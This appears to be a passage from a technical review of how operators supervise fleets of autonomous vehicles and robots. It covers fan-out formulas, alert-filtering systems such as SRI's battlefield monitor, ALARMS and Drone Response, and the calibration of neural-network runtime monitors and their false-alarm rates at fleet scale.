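Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use that word for the number of robots that one person can operate at once. Fan-out depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can run without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person needs, on average, to keep it working towards its goal. The formula is

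fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose each robot can run alone for ten minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention. While one robot runs alone, the operator has time to attend to 20 others, so she can supervise 21 in all.

To manage 21, she would have to be busy every second, and the robots would have to need her strictly one after another. Nehme and Cummings reject both conditions, because people solve complex problems one at a time and requests therefore queue. Cummings and her colleagues added the waiting time to the interaction time:

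fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

An average wait of one minute raises the bottom of the fraction from 30 seconds to 90. The result is 600 / 90 + 1, or 7.7, which means seven whole vehicles. (At 7.7 vehicles, on average one is either waiting or receiving attention at any moment.)

A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. Queues grow with the fleet, so a manager cannot use the wait measured in a small trial in the formula for a large fleet. If requests arrive at random and vary in length around the same 30-second average, standard queueing theory gives a mean wait of about 11 seconds with seven vehicles and about 95 seconds with 21. Most of a one-minute wait with seven vehicles would therefore have to come from something other than the queue.

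Waiting times probably explain the drop from 21 vehicles to seven. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) found that adding them to a simulation of unmanned aircraft cut the predicted number of vehicles one operator could control by up to 67 per cent, about the same proportion. The main cause was loss of situation awareness, meaning that the operator did not realise a vehicle needed her. Even in a highly automated system that involved her only in exceptions, capacity fell by 36 per cent.

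Alerts affect both kinds of delay. A good alert shortens the time a vehicle waits unnoticed, but every needless one uses up the operator's attention. If each robot in the example sent three needless alerts for every real request, and each alert took ten seconds to dismiss, the interaction time would double to a minute. Fan-out would fall from 21 to 11, even without counting waiting time.

Neglect time can mean how long a robot can manage alone or how long its operator believes it can. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. An operator who expects trouble after three minutes will check a robot that could have run for ten, so the older models overestimate how many robots she can handle.

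Both formulas also treat the vehicles as identical. Nehme and Cummings point out that switching between unlike vehicles or tasks takes extra time, because the operator has to change her mental picture of the situation. She also has to choose which vehicle to serve first, by order of arrival or by task priority. Neither formula includes a measure of mission performance.

### SRI and the value of an alert

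Fan-out helps a manager decide how many vehicles to assign to an operator, but not which messages to send her. By 2003, SRI International, a research institute in California, had built software to select those messages. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2011) describes two versions, one for army commanders whose units contained up to several hundred soldiers and vehicles, and one for the supervisor of a few robots.

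The army version compared incoming reports with a machine-readable plan, because the same event can be harmless under one plan and serious under another. For example, a squad of ten may have to be at a certain hill by seven o'clock. If the squad is strung out along a curving road, there may be nobody near the average of the ten positions. One soldier on the hill is enough if the task is to watch a valley, but an attack may need all ten. Wilkins and colleagues therefore gave each type of mission its own rules for judging where a unit was and whether it was late.

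They distinguished the value of information from the value of an alert. Information is valuable if it helps the user make a decision and she doesn't already know it. The value of an alert also depends on how much the interruption would disrupt her. News of a delayed truck may be valuable, yet not worth sending to a commander who is under fire. An alert can also be valuable when the information in it is not, such as when a commander has known for hours that a bridge is closed but is about to send a convoy over it and seems to have forgotten.

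In principle, a designer could calculate these values from the probability and worth of every outcome. Wilkins and colleagues thought this impossible in a battle, because nobody can list all the outcomes. They instead used rules to sort each possible alert into one of a few classes, and they argue that a decision seldom needs an exact value. For example, a driver reads the fuel gauge to decide whether to stop before her destination, and the precise level no longer matters once she has decided.

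A report passed through these steps:

1. A first program discarded reports about irrelevant units and reports that contained no significant change.
2. The main program compared the remaining reports with the plan. By default, a unit counted as out of position beyond 150 metres and late after 30 seconds, and a mission that needed tight coordination could have stricter limits.
3. It then checked what the user had recently received. It withheld a second alert of the same type about the same object for 90 seconds if it concerned the enemy, or 120 seconds if it concerned friendly units.
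4. If the situation kept getting worse, further alerts had to pass additional thresholds. An approaching enemy force, for example, had to be significantly closer or stronger than at the last alert.
5. The program merged related alerts about several subordinate units, then gave the result one of four priorities. The highest, "flash", was generally for threats to life.

An alert more than 12 minutes old no longer counted against a new one, because the user might have forgotten it.

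The list of recent alerts was also the software's only model of what an individual user knew. Wilkins and colleagues assumed that users were aware of any alert the software had recently sent them. If a user was on the radio when a friendly-fire warning arrived, the software could suppress repeats of it for two minutes even though the user had never read it. The ship's bridge standard is safer here because it requires an acknowledgement.

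Wilkins and colleagues tested the army version on a simulated battle. They report 78 alerts in 13.5 hours at one level of command and 36 in 1.5 hours at another, both from the same scenario.

| Copy of the software | Alerts | Period | Flash alerts | Rate in the last 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battalion (400 to 600 people and vehicles) | 78 | 13.5 hours | 26 | About 8 per ten minutes |
| Company (about 100) | 36 | 1.5 hours | 14 | 4 per ten minutes |
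| Platoon (about 30) | 7 | 1.5 hours | 2 | Fewer than 1 per ten minutes |

The first 12 hours of the scenario were a script of a few dozen reports, and only the last 90 minutes were simulated in detail. All but five of the battalion's alerts came in those 90 minutes. The battalion averaged just under one alert every ten minutes over the whole period, which would satisfy the plant industry's limit for steady running. During the 90 minutes of fighting, it received eight every ten minutes, close to the limit for a major upset.

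The software still filtered out most events. In those 90 minutes, the first program received more than 45,000 events and passed on 13,000, from which the battalion's copy produced 73 alerts. The developers and their military experts judged that the software had caught every important situation. They also judged that fewer than 10 per cent of the alerts should not have gone out, and that none of these were flash alerts.

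Wilkins and colleagues call such judgements subjective, since experts differ in what they want to hear about. The two main evaluators were also the project's main outside collaborators. An expert who reviews a list of alerts afterwards can judge whether each was informative, but she isn't commanding a battalion at the time, so she doesn't experience the disruption. The value of an alert was supposed to account for that disruption. Wilkins and colleagues had no firm data on how many unwanted alerts it would take to harm a user's performance.

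The robot version showed that the same event can need different handling depending on who receives the alert. When a robot lost sight of the target it was following, its control software needed the alert at once so that it could adjust the robot's sensors and search. Because the robot might find the target again within seconds, the designers added an adjustable delay before alerting the supervisor. They ran the system in simulation and on two real robots chasing two others. They reported that alerts about silent robots helped people find faults sooner, but gave no measurements of the supervisors' performance.

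### ALARMS: whether the pilot has time to respond

A late alert may leave the operator no time to act. ALARMS, a NASA-funded, three-stage design for airliner cockpits (Carlin, Schurr and Marecki, 2012), addresses this by treating alerting the pilot and letting the automation act as two options in a single decision.

The first is a table of which aircraft systems can warn of which hazards, and how urgently. The project identified 60 systems and 20 hazards. A "directive" requires a response in under 10 seconds, a "warning" in 10 to 15 seconds and a "caution" in under 40 seconds. An "advisory" is not time-critical.

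In the second stage, Carlin and colleagues infer hazards from alerts using a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. An altitude error, for instance, can trigger alerts from both the vertical navigation system and the traffic display. An alert from one raises the estimated probability of an altitude error, and alerts from both raise it further. The pilot then has one hazard to think about instead of two messages.

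The third stage is a planner that chooses how much of the work to give the pilot. At low levels of automation, the display gives her the information and leaves the decision to her. At middle levels, the system might work out several manoeuvres for her to choose from, and at high levels it acts by itself. The designers assign a larger reward to hazards that the pilot handles, but assume that she takes longer. No reward is available after a deadline. For a single hazard, the planner in effect compares

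value of an option = its reward × the probability of finishing before the deadline

With invented numbers, the choice changes as time runs out:

| | 15 seconds left | 5 seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot handles it (reward 10) | 10 × 0.9 = 9 | 10 × 0.3 = 3 |
| Automation handles it (reward 6) | 6 × 1.0 = 6 | 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 |

Carlin and colleagues demonstrated the planner on four sensors and two hazards, bad weather at "caution" and an altitude error at "advisory", with a deadline of 20 seconds. The planner assigned both hazards to the pilot when there was plenty of time left. Closer to the deadline, it reassigned the less severe altitude error to the automation. When they increased the reward for correcting altitude, it reassigned the weather hazard instead. The planner made the switch earlier during landing, when they assumed that a pilot works less efficiently.

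The planner took 40.5 seconds to solve this small problem, twice as long as its deadline allowed. The designers therefore intended to compute the plans beforehand and look them up in flight. With 20 hazards, each either absent or at one of four levels, there are about 95 trillion combinations, so a stored table could cover only a small share of them.

The connection between the second and third stages is a weakness. The network produces probabilities, but a threshold reduces them to the highest alert level for which there is evidence, and the planner treats that level as certain. A hazard that is probably a sensor fault and one that is nearly certain can therefore lead to the same plan, although the first may not justify interrupting a pilot during landing. The planner's only information about the pilot's condition is the phase of flight, so it cannot distinguish a pilot who is free from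 one already dealing with an emergency. Carlin and colleagues planned a more detailed model of the pilot, and report no test with pilots.

### Alert conditions that the operator writes

Another approach is to ask the operator beforehand what she wants to know. *An Alert-Generation Framework for Improving Resiliency in Human-Supervised, Multi-Agent Teams* (Al-Hussaini, Gregory and colleagues, 2019) describes such a system for robots that search a disaster area. The robots can communicate with their supervisors only near a few widely spaced beacons, so each leaves with long instructions, such as "explore this area, rescue any disabled robot you meet, and be at the bridge between two and three o'clock". By the time a supervisor learns that a plan has gone wrong, it may be too late to help, so the alerts have to be about future events.

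The system first breaks each robot's instructions into a chart of tasks and the conditions for moving between them. Whenever a robot returns with news, the software runs many quick simulations of the whole team from the latest information. The supervisor states what worries her in temporal logic, a notation for claims about when things happen. A condition might read

P≥0.6 [ ◇(20,40) robot 1 is in a risky area ]

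The diamond means "at some time", the numbers beside it give a window of 20 to 40 minutes from now, and the P term requires a probability of at least 0.6. If robot 1 enters a risky area during that window in 700 of 1,000 simulated missions, the estimated probability is 0.7, so the supervisor gets an alert.

Simulation can reveal consequences that a busy person would miss. In one set of examples, when one robot broke down, another's chance of making a planned meeting fell by up to 41 per cent, depending on where and when the breakdown happened.

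Rare problems need many more runs. Suppose a supervisor tells a robot to rescue disabled robots but forgets to add "which has not been helped yet". If a rescue fails, the robot goes back to exploring, finds the same disabled robot and tries again, perhaps indefinitely. In 20,000 ordinary simulations, Al-Hussaini and colleagues estimated the probability of this loop at 0.00015, which amounts to three occurrences. They then forced the triggering events to happen in every run, found how often the loop followed, and multiplied:

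P(loop) = P(loop, given the trigger) × P(trigger)

With 500 runs, they estimated the probability at 0.00013, close to the 0.00015 implied by three occurrences in 20,000 runs. That is 40 times fewer runs, although they claim a reduction of at least a hundredfold. The agreement is weak evidence that the method is accurate, because three occurrences in 20,000 runs are compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 0.00003 to 0.0004. The method also works only if the designers have found every trigger and know how often each occurs.

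The system can answer some questions without probabilities. Suppose a robot breaks down in area 2, and a second robot was last seen in area 3 with instructions to go on to area 4. The software checks whether the second robot's task chart contains any path back to area 2, and whether any other robot could bring it new orders. If neither is possible, the second robot will not come to help, and the supervisor can send a different one. A similar check on distance and top speed can prove that a robot will be late. These conclusions are certain only if the instructions and the last reports are correct.

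The supervisor's conditions express her own priorities, so the software has to guess less about them. But she can write conditions only for problems she has imagined, and she has to choose how probable each problem must be to warrant an alert. The cost rule from signal detection theory offers a starting point for setting these thresholds. Al-Hussaini and colleagues left the choice of thresholds and user studies for later work.

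### Drone Response: priorities that change during the mission

An alert condition or threshold chosen before a mission may be wrong an hour into it. Drone Response, a system for emergency crews who search with several drones, lets both people and software change the alert rules during flight. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) describes the system's triage model.

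Each type of alert starts with a default rule that the system's intended users helped to set. The rule either classes the alert as essential or gives it a priority from 1 to 5. When a drone or the ground station raises an alert, the triage software looks up the alert's rule for each open view, such as the map. It always displays essential alerts immediately. It displays alerts with a priority only if they would not push the number on screen above a maximum.

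Suppose the map can show five alerts and already shows four when two more arrive, one about a possible sighting of a swimmer and one about a slightly late drone. If the sighting has the higher priority, it takes the last place and the delay alert is not shown. The crew might later raise the priority of delays because the light is fading. The software might also show fewer alerts if it detects that the operator is responding more slowly.

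This cap applies to what the operator sees, so it suits a shared operator, but it fails if a cautious committee marks half the list essential. Slower responses are also ambiguous, because they may mean either that the operator has too many trivial alerts or that she is working on a difficult rescue and urgently needs the next update.

When an operator and the software share control, they can also repeatedly override each other. Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe a drone flying over a river. Its sensors misread sunlight on the water and trigger an automatic landing, the operator orders it to climb, and the automation takes over again. The researchers suggest detecting this kind of conflict and restricting the drone's autonomy until a person restores it. A similar conflict could arise over alert priorities if an operator kept promoting an alert that the software kept demoting, and a similar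 rule favouring the operator would seem sensible.

The system also has a procedure for when the operator does not respond. If a drone's camera software detects what may be a person but rates the detection as unreliable, it requests confirmation or rejection from the operator. If no answer arrives within a set time, the software logs the failure and the drone makes the decision autonomously. This keeps the drone from hovering while it waits for an answer, but it returns the decision to the software that rated the detection as unreliable.

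Cleland-Huang and colleagues call their design a vision supported by examples. They had built prototypes of all the components but had integrated only some into the full system. Emergency crews could fly real drones with it, but the formal user studies of its screens took place in a simulator. The researchers wanted further experiments in noisier and more stressful conditions.

### Estimating the value before anyone has looked

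All four designs depend on software being able to estimate what an alert is worth before the operator has seen it. A simple version of the calculation is

value of an alert = p × r × H − C

where p is the probability that the hazard is real, r the chance that the operator's response prevents the harm, H the size of the harm and C the cost of interrupting her. Take the taxi that has met an unfamiliar silver object. Let C be one minute of the operator's time, let the harm from hitting a cyclist be equivalent to 1,000 minutes (far too low, but convenient), and suppose that she could prevent it half the time. If one such object in 100 is a cyclist, the alert is worth 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 − 1, or 4. If it is one in 1,000, the value is −0.5 and the service should stay silent. Nothing in the message "unfamiliar input" shows which figure is right.

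The assumption is much safer for a late squad or a missed meeting, because engineers can define those events beforehand, estimate their probability and specify how each would affect the plan. For anything else, an alert's value depends partly on information that the operator has and the software lacks. Wilkins and colleagues give the example of a commander concerned about how the international media will report an operation. To handle such cases, they use reporting requirements, which are instructions to pass on certain facts even when the software cannot determine why they matter.

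Shorter interruptions also reduce the information the software needs. The SRI alerts were short enough for the user to judge at a glance, with details available on request. If a glance at the taxi's camera picture took a tenth of a minute, the alert would be worth 0.4 even at the lower probability. The service would then need to decide only whether something deserved a glance. However, the time spent on glances would still add up, as it did for the students in the simulated chemical plant.

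Hidden alerts are harder to deal with because the operator never responds to them. Drone Response can use machine-learned priority rules, but software that learns only from the operator's responses would have no evidence that it had ranked a hidden alert too low. Conklin and colleagues' proposal to send a sample of hidden items to a reviewer would provide some of that evidence. None of the four papers reports comparing operators' decisions with and without its filter. Such a trial would have to count the hazards that operators handled in time, including those behind alerts the filter had withheld, and run long enough for operators to start assuming that no alert means no hazard.

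## Turning anomaly scores into alerts, 2016 to 2026

The message "unfamiliar input" is vague because the taxi's vision system is a neural network, a program that engineers tune on thousands of labelled images until its answers are mostly right. None of its millions of numerical settings has a known safe range. The network also produces an answer for every image, however strange. If it mistakes the silver foil for open road, it outputs an ordinary "road clear", and nothing crosses a limit.

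Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) note in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that engineers use neural networks mostly for tasks they cannot fully specify. For the same reason, engineers cannot list everything that would count as a fault. Many monitors therefore compare new data with examples of normal operation and score how unusual the data are, but somebody still has to decide which scores become alerts.

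### What each kind of monitor can miss

Rule checks on signals most closely resemble plant alarms. Schirmer, Torens and colleagues give examples for unmanned aircraft in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*. A laser sensor must deliver a value every second, and an aircraft that receives a command to climb must gain height within three seconds. When the data break such a rule, the operator knows what is wrong, but a network's output can satisfy every rule and still be wrong.

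Consistency checks compare two sources that should agree, such as a position from satellite navigation and one from a camera. They can expose an output that looks plausible by itself. They only work when a second source is available, and they miss errors that both sources share. Dario and colleagues point out that computer vision has no straightforward alternative to neural networks, so the obvious second source is another network.

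Detectors of unfamiliar input check the data before the main network uses it. Some measure simple properties such as brightness. Others use a second network that has learned to compress and reconstruct normal images. It reconstructs unfamiliar images poorly, and the size of the error is the anomaly score. These detectors miss familiar scenes that the main network misinterprets. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), a system that steers a taxiing aircraft fails when its network confuses ordinary painted runway markings with the centreline.

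The reverse problem appears in *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), which describes tests of a Volkswagen ID.3 linked to a remote control centre. A pedestrian lay in the road in front of the car, and the monitor flagged the scene as unknown. In a second iteration the scene counted as known and the monitor no longer flagged it, although the pedestrian was in just as much danger.

Uncertainty estimates rely on the network's own outputs. In 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed a simple baseline, flagging an answer when the network's confidence in it is low. Engineers can also train several networks separately and treat differences between their answers as a warning. However, neural networks often assign very high confidence to wrong answers, and several networks trained on the same images may make the same mistake.

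Dario and colleagues tested how well different monitors catch errors that the others miss, using a network that finds the runway in images of the view from a landing aircraft. One monitor checked whether the aircraft was within the approach path they had designed the system for, a second checked the image for unusual brightness, colour and detail, and a third checked for unusual activity inside the network. The network was wrong on about 20.2% of the 2,212 computer-generated test images, which showed 79 runways absent from its training data.

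| Monitor (per 1,000 images) | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 46 | 159 | 22% |
| Unfamiliar input | 41 | 150 | 21% |
| Network activity | 40 | 66 | 38% |
| All three | 97 | 311 | 24% |

The three monitors caught mostly different errors, as Dario and colleagues had hoped. Yet a device that rejected images at random would score 20 per cent in the last column, so the first two monitors did little better than chance at picking out errors. (The first was not trying to. By its own rule, it should reject an image from outside the approach path even if the network finds the runway.)

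The unfamiliar-input monitor did much better when the researchers degraded the images. With heavy random noise, the network failed on 816 of 1,000 images. The unfamiliar-input monitor caught all of these failures, while the network-activity monitor caught 47. In moderate fog, the unfamiliar-input monitor did less well, catching 199 of the network's 261 failures and rejecting 587 images that the network had handled correctly. Those 587 images did contain fog and were unusual inputs, so an operator would have received nuisance alerts rather than false alarms.

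### Calibrating on normal examples

A novelty score of 0.93 means nothing until somebody compares it with the scores of ordinary images. Conformal calibration makes the comparison in a way that limits false alarms:

1. Collect n normal examples that played no part in training the monitor, and compute a score for each.
2. Compute the score of the new image.
3. Count how many of the n calibration scores are at least as high, and compute

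p = (count + 1) / (n + 1)

4. Alert if p is at or below a chosen limit, ε.

Suppose an engineer has 999 calibration images and four of them score at least as high as the new one. Then p is 5 / 1,000, or 0.005. The service would send an alert if ε were 1 per cent, but not if it were 0.1 per cent.

The method works because a new normal image is equally likely to take any rank among normal scores. Among 1,000 such scores, including its own, it has one chance in 1,000 of being the highest. The false alarm rate therefore averages no more than ε, whatever scoring method the engineer uses.

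The smallest possible p is 1 / (n + 1), so a limit of 0.1 per cent needs at least 999 calibration examples. The added ones in the formula matter when n is small. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, leave them out, so an image that scores higher than all the calibration images gets a p of zero and counts as an anomaly at any limit. One of their experiments had 127 calibration images. By chance alone, about one normal image in 128 would score higher than all of them, which makes the lowest achievable false alarm rate 0.8 per cent. (They do not raise alarms on single images, which limits the harm.)

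The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. With 999 examples and a limit of 0.1 per cent, there is about a one in seven chance that her set gives a true rate above 0.2 per cent. Every taxi that uses this set would then have more than twice the intended rate of false alarms.

The guarantee also does not cover missed hazards. A monitor that gave each image a random score would keep its false alarm rate at 0.1 per cent but catch only 0.1 per cent of hazards.

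The calculation assumes the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new one is equally likely. Consecutive video frames break this assumption because they show nearly the same scene. If a speck of mud gives one frame a p-value of 0.001, the next nine frames will probably get a similar value. The average false alarm rate may still be right over thousands of drives, but the alarms come in bursts.

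Calibrating on consecutive frames is a bigger problem. At ten frames a second, 999 frames from one sunny drive cover only 100 seconds and don't show how rain affects the scores. Engineers can reduce the problem by taking one frame from each of many drives, but they cannot sample conditions the fleet has not yet encountered.

A threshold chosen on one set of data can fail on another. *RESCUE* (2026), which evaluates monitors for robots, includes one whose threshold was supposed to give false alarms in 5 per cent of episodes but gave them in 26.5 per cent.

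### Calibrating on hazardous examples

In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) calibrate on dangerous examples instead of normal ones. This limits the rate of missed dangers but not the rate of false alarms.

In their driving test, software predicts where nearby road users will go. The safety score is the predicted distance to another road user, weighted so that anyone in the car's direction of travel counts as closer. A situation is unsafe if the true distance later falls below a set limit. The researchers gather m past situations that turned out to be unsafe and look up the score that the software had predicted for each. For a new situation, they compute

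q = (number of unsafe examples with a lower score + 1) / (m + 1)

and alert if q is at or below 1 − ε. A random draw settles ties. The chance of missing an unsafe situation is then at most

ε + 1 / (m + 1)

With a target miss rate of 5 per cent and 30 unsafe examples, the second term is 1/31, or 3.2 per cent, which leaves 1.8 per cent for ε. The service alerts whenever q is 0.982 or less, so it gives no alert only if q is 1, meaning the new situation looks safer than all 30 unsafe examples. If the new situation is unsafe, it is equally likely to take any of the 31 places in the ranking, so it ranks as the safest-looking, and is missed, one time in 31.

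With fewer than 20 unsafe examples, the formula can reach a 5 per cent miss rate only by alerting every time. Even so, 20 or 30 examples is few compared with the standard statistical bound that Luo and colleagues cite. By their calculation, that bound needs about 600 unsafe examples to show with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor misses fewer than one in 20. This comparison somewhat overstates their method's advantage, because an exact calculation needs only 59 examples if the monitor catches them all.

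The researchers tested the method on recordings of real traffic in Boston and Singapore, using 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration. The miss rate stayed within the bound, and the system gave false alarms in well under 1 per cent of safe situations. A robot that picks up objects was harder to monitor. With a target miss rate of 5 per cent, the system missed 5 per cent of failed grasps and gave false alarms on 11 per cent of successful ones. When the researchers replaced the safety score with random numbers, the bound on misses still held, but only because the system then alerted in at least 90 per cent of safe cases.

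Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may reassure a single driver more than a company with a large fleet, because it limits the chance of each miss but allows misses to occur together. For example, a thousand taxis that share one prediction program could all misjudge the same kind of situation on the first snowy morning of winter. The researchers reshuffled their recordings 100 times and found that the miss rate hardly varied, but reshuffling the same recordings cannot show what happens when the weather changes.

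The method suits hazards that engineers have already seen, such as cars that come too close. To use it for unforeseen hazards like the silver foil, they would need a few dozen examples of dangerous objects that are statistically similar to the next one, which nobody has anticipated.

### Ten checks a second, three thousand vehicles

A false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent sounds strict. But a monitor that checks ten frames a second makes 36,000 checks an hour:

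36,000 × 0.001 = 36 false alerts an hour for each vehicle

36 × 3,000 = 108,000 false alerts an hour for a fleet of 3,000

At a minute each, these alerts would occupy 1,800 operators, and by the base-rate calculation hardly any alert they saw would be true.

Suppose the company wanted at most one false alert per vehicle per day. A vehicle in continuous service makes 864,000 checks a day, so ε would have to be about one in 864,000, and conformal calibration would need nearly 864,000 normal examples, preferably from separate drives. The fleet would still produce 125 false alerts an hour. Under the plant industry's limit of one alarm per operator every ten minutes, the false alerts alone would require 21 operators.

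*Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) uses the term "false alarm budget" for the number of false alarms a fleet can process. Its detector finds 23.4 per cent of anomalies at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, and 52.9 per cent at 5 per cent. The paper treats the 1 per cent result as evidence that the method works within a strict budget, but that depends on how often each vehicle checks for anomalies. Even at one check a minute, 3,000 vehicles would produce 1,800 false alerts an hour.

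Multiplying a frame rate by a fleet size estimates the number of alerts correctly only if every false frame becomes a separate alert. Thirty-six false frames in an hour could be 36 isolated flickers or a single plastic bag that stays in view for 3.6 seconds. A service that combines frames into events before alerting anyone would treat these cases very differently.

### From frames to events

The simplest way to combine frames is a persistence rule, like the on-delay for a tank alarm. The service might alert only after three unusual frames in a row. If false frames were independent, three in a row would happen in about one check in a billion, and the whole fleet would have one false alert every nine hours.

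False frames are not independent. Suppose that after one false frame there is a 90 per cent chance that the next is false too. The 36 false frames then come in runs that average ten frames, or 3.6 runs an hour. Of these runs, 81 per cent last at least three frames and pass the rule. The fleet gets about 8,700 false alerts an hour, which is far fewer than 108,000 but about 80,000 times the rate of one every nine hours that an engineer would predict by assuming independence.

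Waiting for a flag to repeat before alerting also misses real problems. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests a monitor for a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. The monitor flags cases in which the path does not match the reasoning. Of the 92 test cases, 25 were real mismatches. When every flag triggered an alert, the monitor caught 22 of the 25 and raised about 16 false alarms. When it needed two flags in a row, a tenth of a second apart, false alarms fell to about two, but it caught only 15 mismatches. With three in a row, it caught 11. The added delay was trivial, but the monitor missed many mismatches because they did not produce flags in consecutive steps. These results count planning steps and don't show whether acting on the alerts would make driving safer.

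A cumulative sum is more forgiving of gaps. It keeps a running total of how far the evidence exceeds an allowance, and never lets the total fall below zero. If x is the evidence from the latest frame, δ the allowance and S the total, then

new S = max(0, old S + x − δ)

and the service alerts when S passes a limit. With an allowance of 1 and a limit of 4, a series of frames might look like this:

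| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence x | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Total S | 0 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 5.1 |

The single high value at frame 2 fades without triggering an alert. The lasting change begins at frame 5 and triggers one at frame 7. If the evidence at frame 6 had dipped to 0.9, a persistence rule would have restarted its count, but the total would have fallen by only 0.1.

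Here, a martingale is a running bet against the claim that everything is normal. The service starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each frame by a factor that depends on p. With a factor of 0.5 / √p, for example, a p of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5 and a p of 1 halves it. If the data are normal and the p-values independent, the factor averages 1, so the expected stake stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is then at most 1 per cent. Three frames in a row with a p of 0.01 would raise a stake of 1 to 125.

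*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that the 1 per cent limit applies to the entire stream of data, however long. If each taxi's day counted as one stream, 3,000 taxis would have at most 30 false alerts a day on average. But the bound requires valid, independent p-values. Three frames taken through the same muddy lens are not independent, so the martingale would count one piece of evidence three times. Cai and Koutsoukos note that when inputs arrive in sequence, the martingale keeps growing even when nothing is wrong.

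A plain martingale also reacts more slowly after a long run of normal data. In the example, the stake typically shrinks by about 18 per cent a frame on such data. After ten minutes, it is so small that a new hazard with a p-value of 0.01 in every frame would take about 72 seconds to trigger an alert. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* describes a version that repeatedly restarts the bet, which detects later changes faster while preserving the limit on false alarms.

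Cai and Koutsoukos deal with both problems by limiting how far back the bet goes. One of their detectors uses only the last few frames. The other redraws each frame several times, bets on the redrawn copies and feeds the results into a cumulative sum. They tested both on a simulated car that brakes for a stopped vehicle, in 200 episodes, 92 of which had heavier rain than the training data. Depending on the settings, the detectors raised zero to two false alarms in the 108 normal episodes, and they detected the heavier rain in all 92 others. The detectors took 12 to 21 frames to respond, or 0.6 to 1 second at 20 frames a second. A car at 95 kilometres an hour travels 16 to 28 metres in that time.

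The researchers counted these false alarms per episode, and the episodes are short. One they plot lasts seven seconds. If the others are similar, the 108 normal episodes total less than 13 minutes of driving. A detector with no false alarms in that time could still plausibly average 14 an hour.

The same researchers painted black lines on a simulated road to mislead a self-driving car. Their detectors flagged all 105 attacks, but nothing in the alerts distinguished the 69 that caused a crash from the other 36.

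Accumulating a weak anomaly score over several frames does not make it reliable. *TRIM* (2026) monitors software that locates objects in three dimensions. When set to catch 95 per cent of errors, it also flags 82.6 per cent of harmless cases using one frame and 77.4 per cent using eight.

Waiting for more evidence can also delay an alert until it is useless. In *RESCUE*, every monitor tested raised more than half of its measurable alarms too late for the robot to recover. One monitor had a false alarm rate of only 2.3 per cent, but the researchers estimated that stopping the robot in response to its alarms did more harm than good.

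### NASA's runway monitor

He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (2024), describe a mainly rule-based monitor for an unmanned aircraft that steers itself down a runway in a flight simulator. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. Once a second, the monitor checks signals from the network, the camera and the aircraft against 28 requirements. If the network violates a requirement, the system can switch to a second network or to a simpler trusted controller, a form of runtime assurance.

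Some requirements concern the aircraft. For example, when it is well to the right of the centreline, its nose must not point further right for more than ten seconds. Others concern the network, whose estimates must not freeze for long or change erratically.

The most interesting rules come from weaknesses that He and Schumann found by running the simulator. The network had been trained on images taken at nine in the morning, and it failed in the afternoon, when the aircraft's own shadow fell on the runway. So one rule allows the system to operate only between 9.00 and 14.30. Because the rule checks the time and not whether there is a shadow, on an overcast afternoon it might stop an aircraft that could have steered perfectly well. Dirt on the lens caused problems only in certain parts of the image, so the monitor switches to the second network, which is worse overall but less sensitive to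 dirt, only when a patch appears in one of those parts.

This turns a vague report of unfamiliar input into a specific one that an operator could act on, but it works only for problems that somebody has already found.

He and Schumann tolerate short, infrequent violations to avoid too many false alarms. Under the ten-second rule, this tolerance can let an aircraft drift off course. At five metres a second with its nose two degrees off, an aircraft drifts 1.7 metres to the side in ten seconds. At ten degrees it drifts almost nine metres, which is presumably why a separate rule limits large heading errors.

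They do not report how many false alarms remain per second, per run or per hour. A run takes about three minutes, so even one false alarm per run would mean 20 an hour. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), which also simulates a taxiing aircraft, reports that its calibrated monitor almost never triggers the fallback wrongly, but it also gives this as a rate rather than a number per hour.

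An operator's workload depends on alerts per hour, which none of these evaluations measures. Dario and colleagues count images, Luo and colleagues count situations, and *RESCUE* counts episodes. Converting their figures to alerts per hour requires knowing how often a vehicle meets a new situation and how long a false alarm lasts, which separate test cases cannot provide.

Continuous recordings of normal driving can be used to measure how often a monitor raises false alerts. A company needs 72 hours of such driving without a false alert to show with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor produces fewer than one per vehicle per day. A fleet of 3,000 taxis accumulates 72 hours of driving in under a minute and a half, but a useful sample would have to include rain, darkness and roadworks, and someone would have to check that each stretch of driving was normal.

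## Ranking and routing assurance alerts by risk and time, 2017 to 2026

Who gets an alert should depend on the anomaly score, whether the vehicle's safety relies on what has changed, and how much time there is to respond. Engineers usually record what safety relies on in the assurance case, before the vehicle enters service. Since 2017, several research groups have tried to connect assurance cases to live data so that a failed assumption can raise an alert.

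### A claim, its assumption and its evidence

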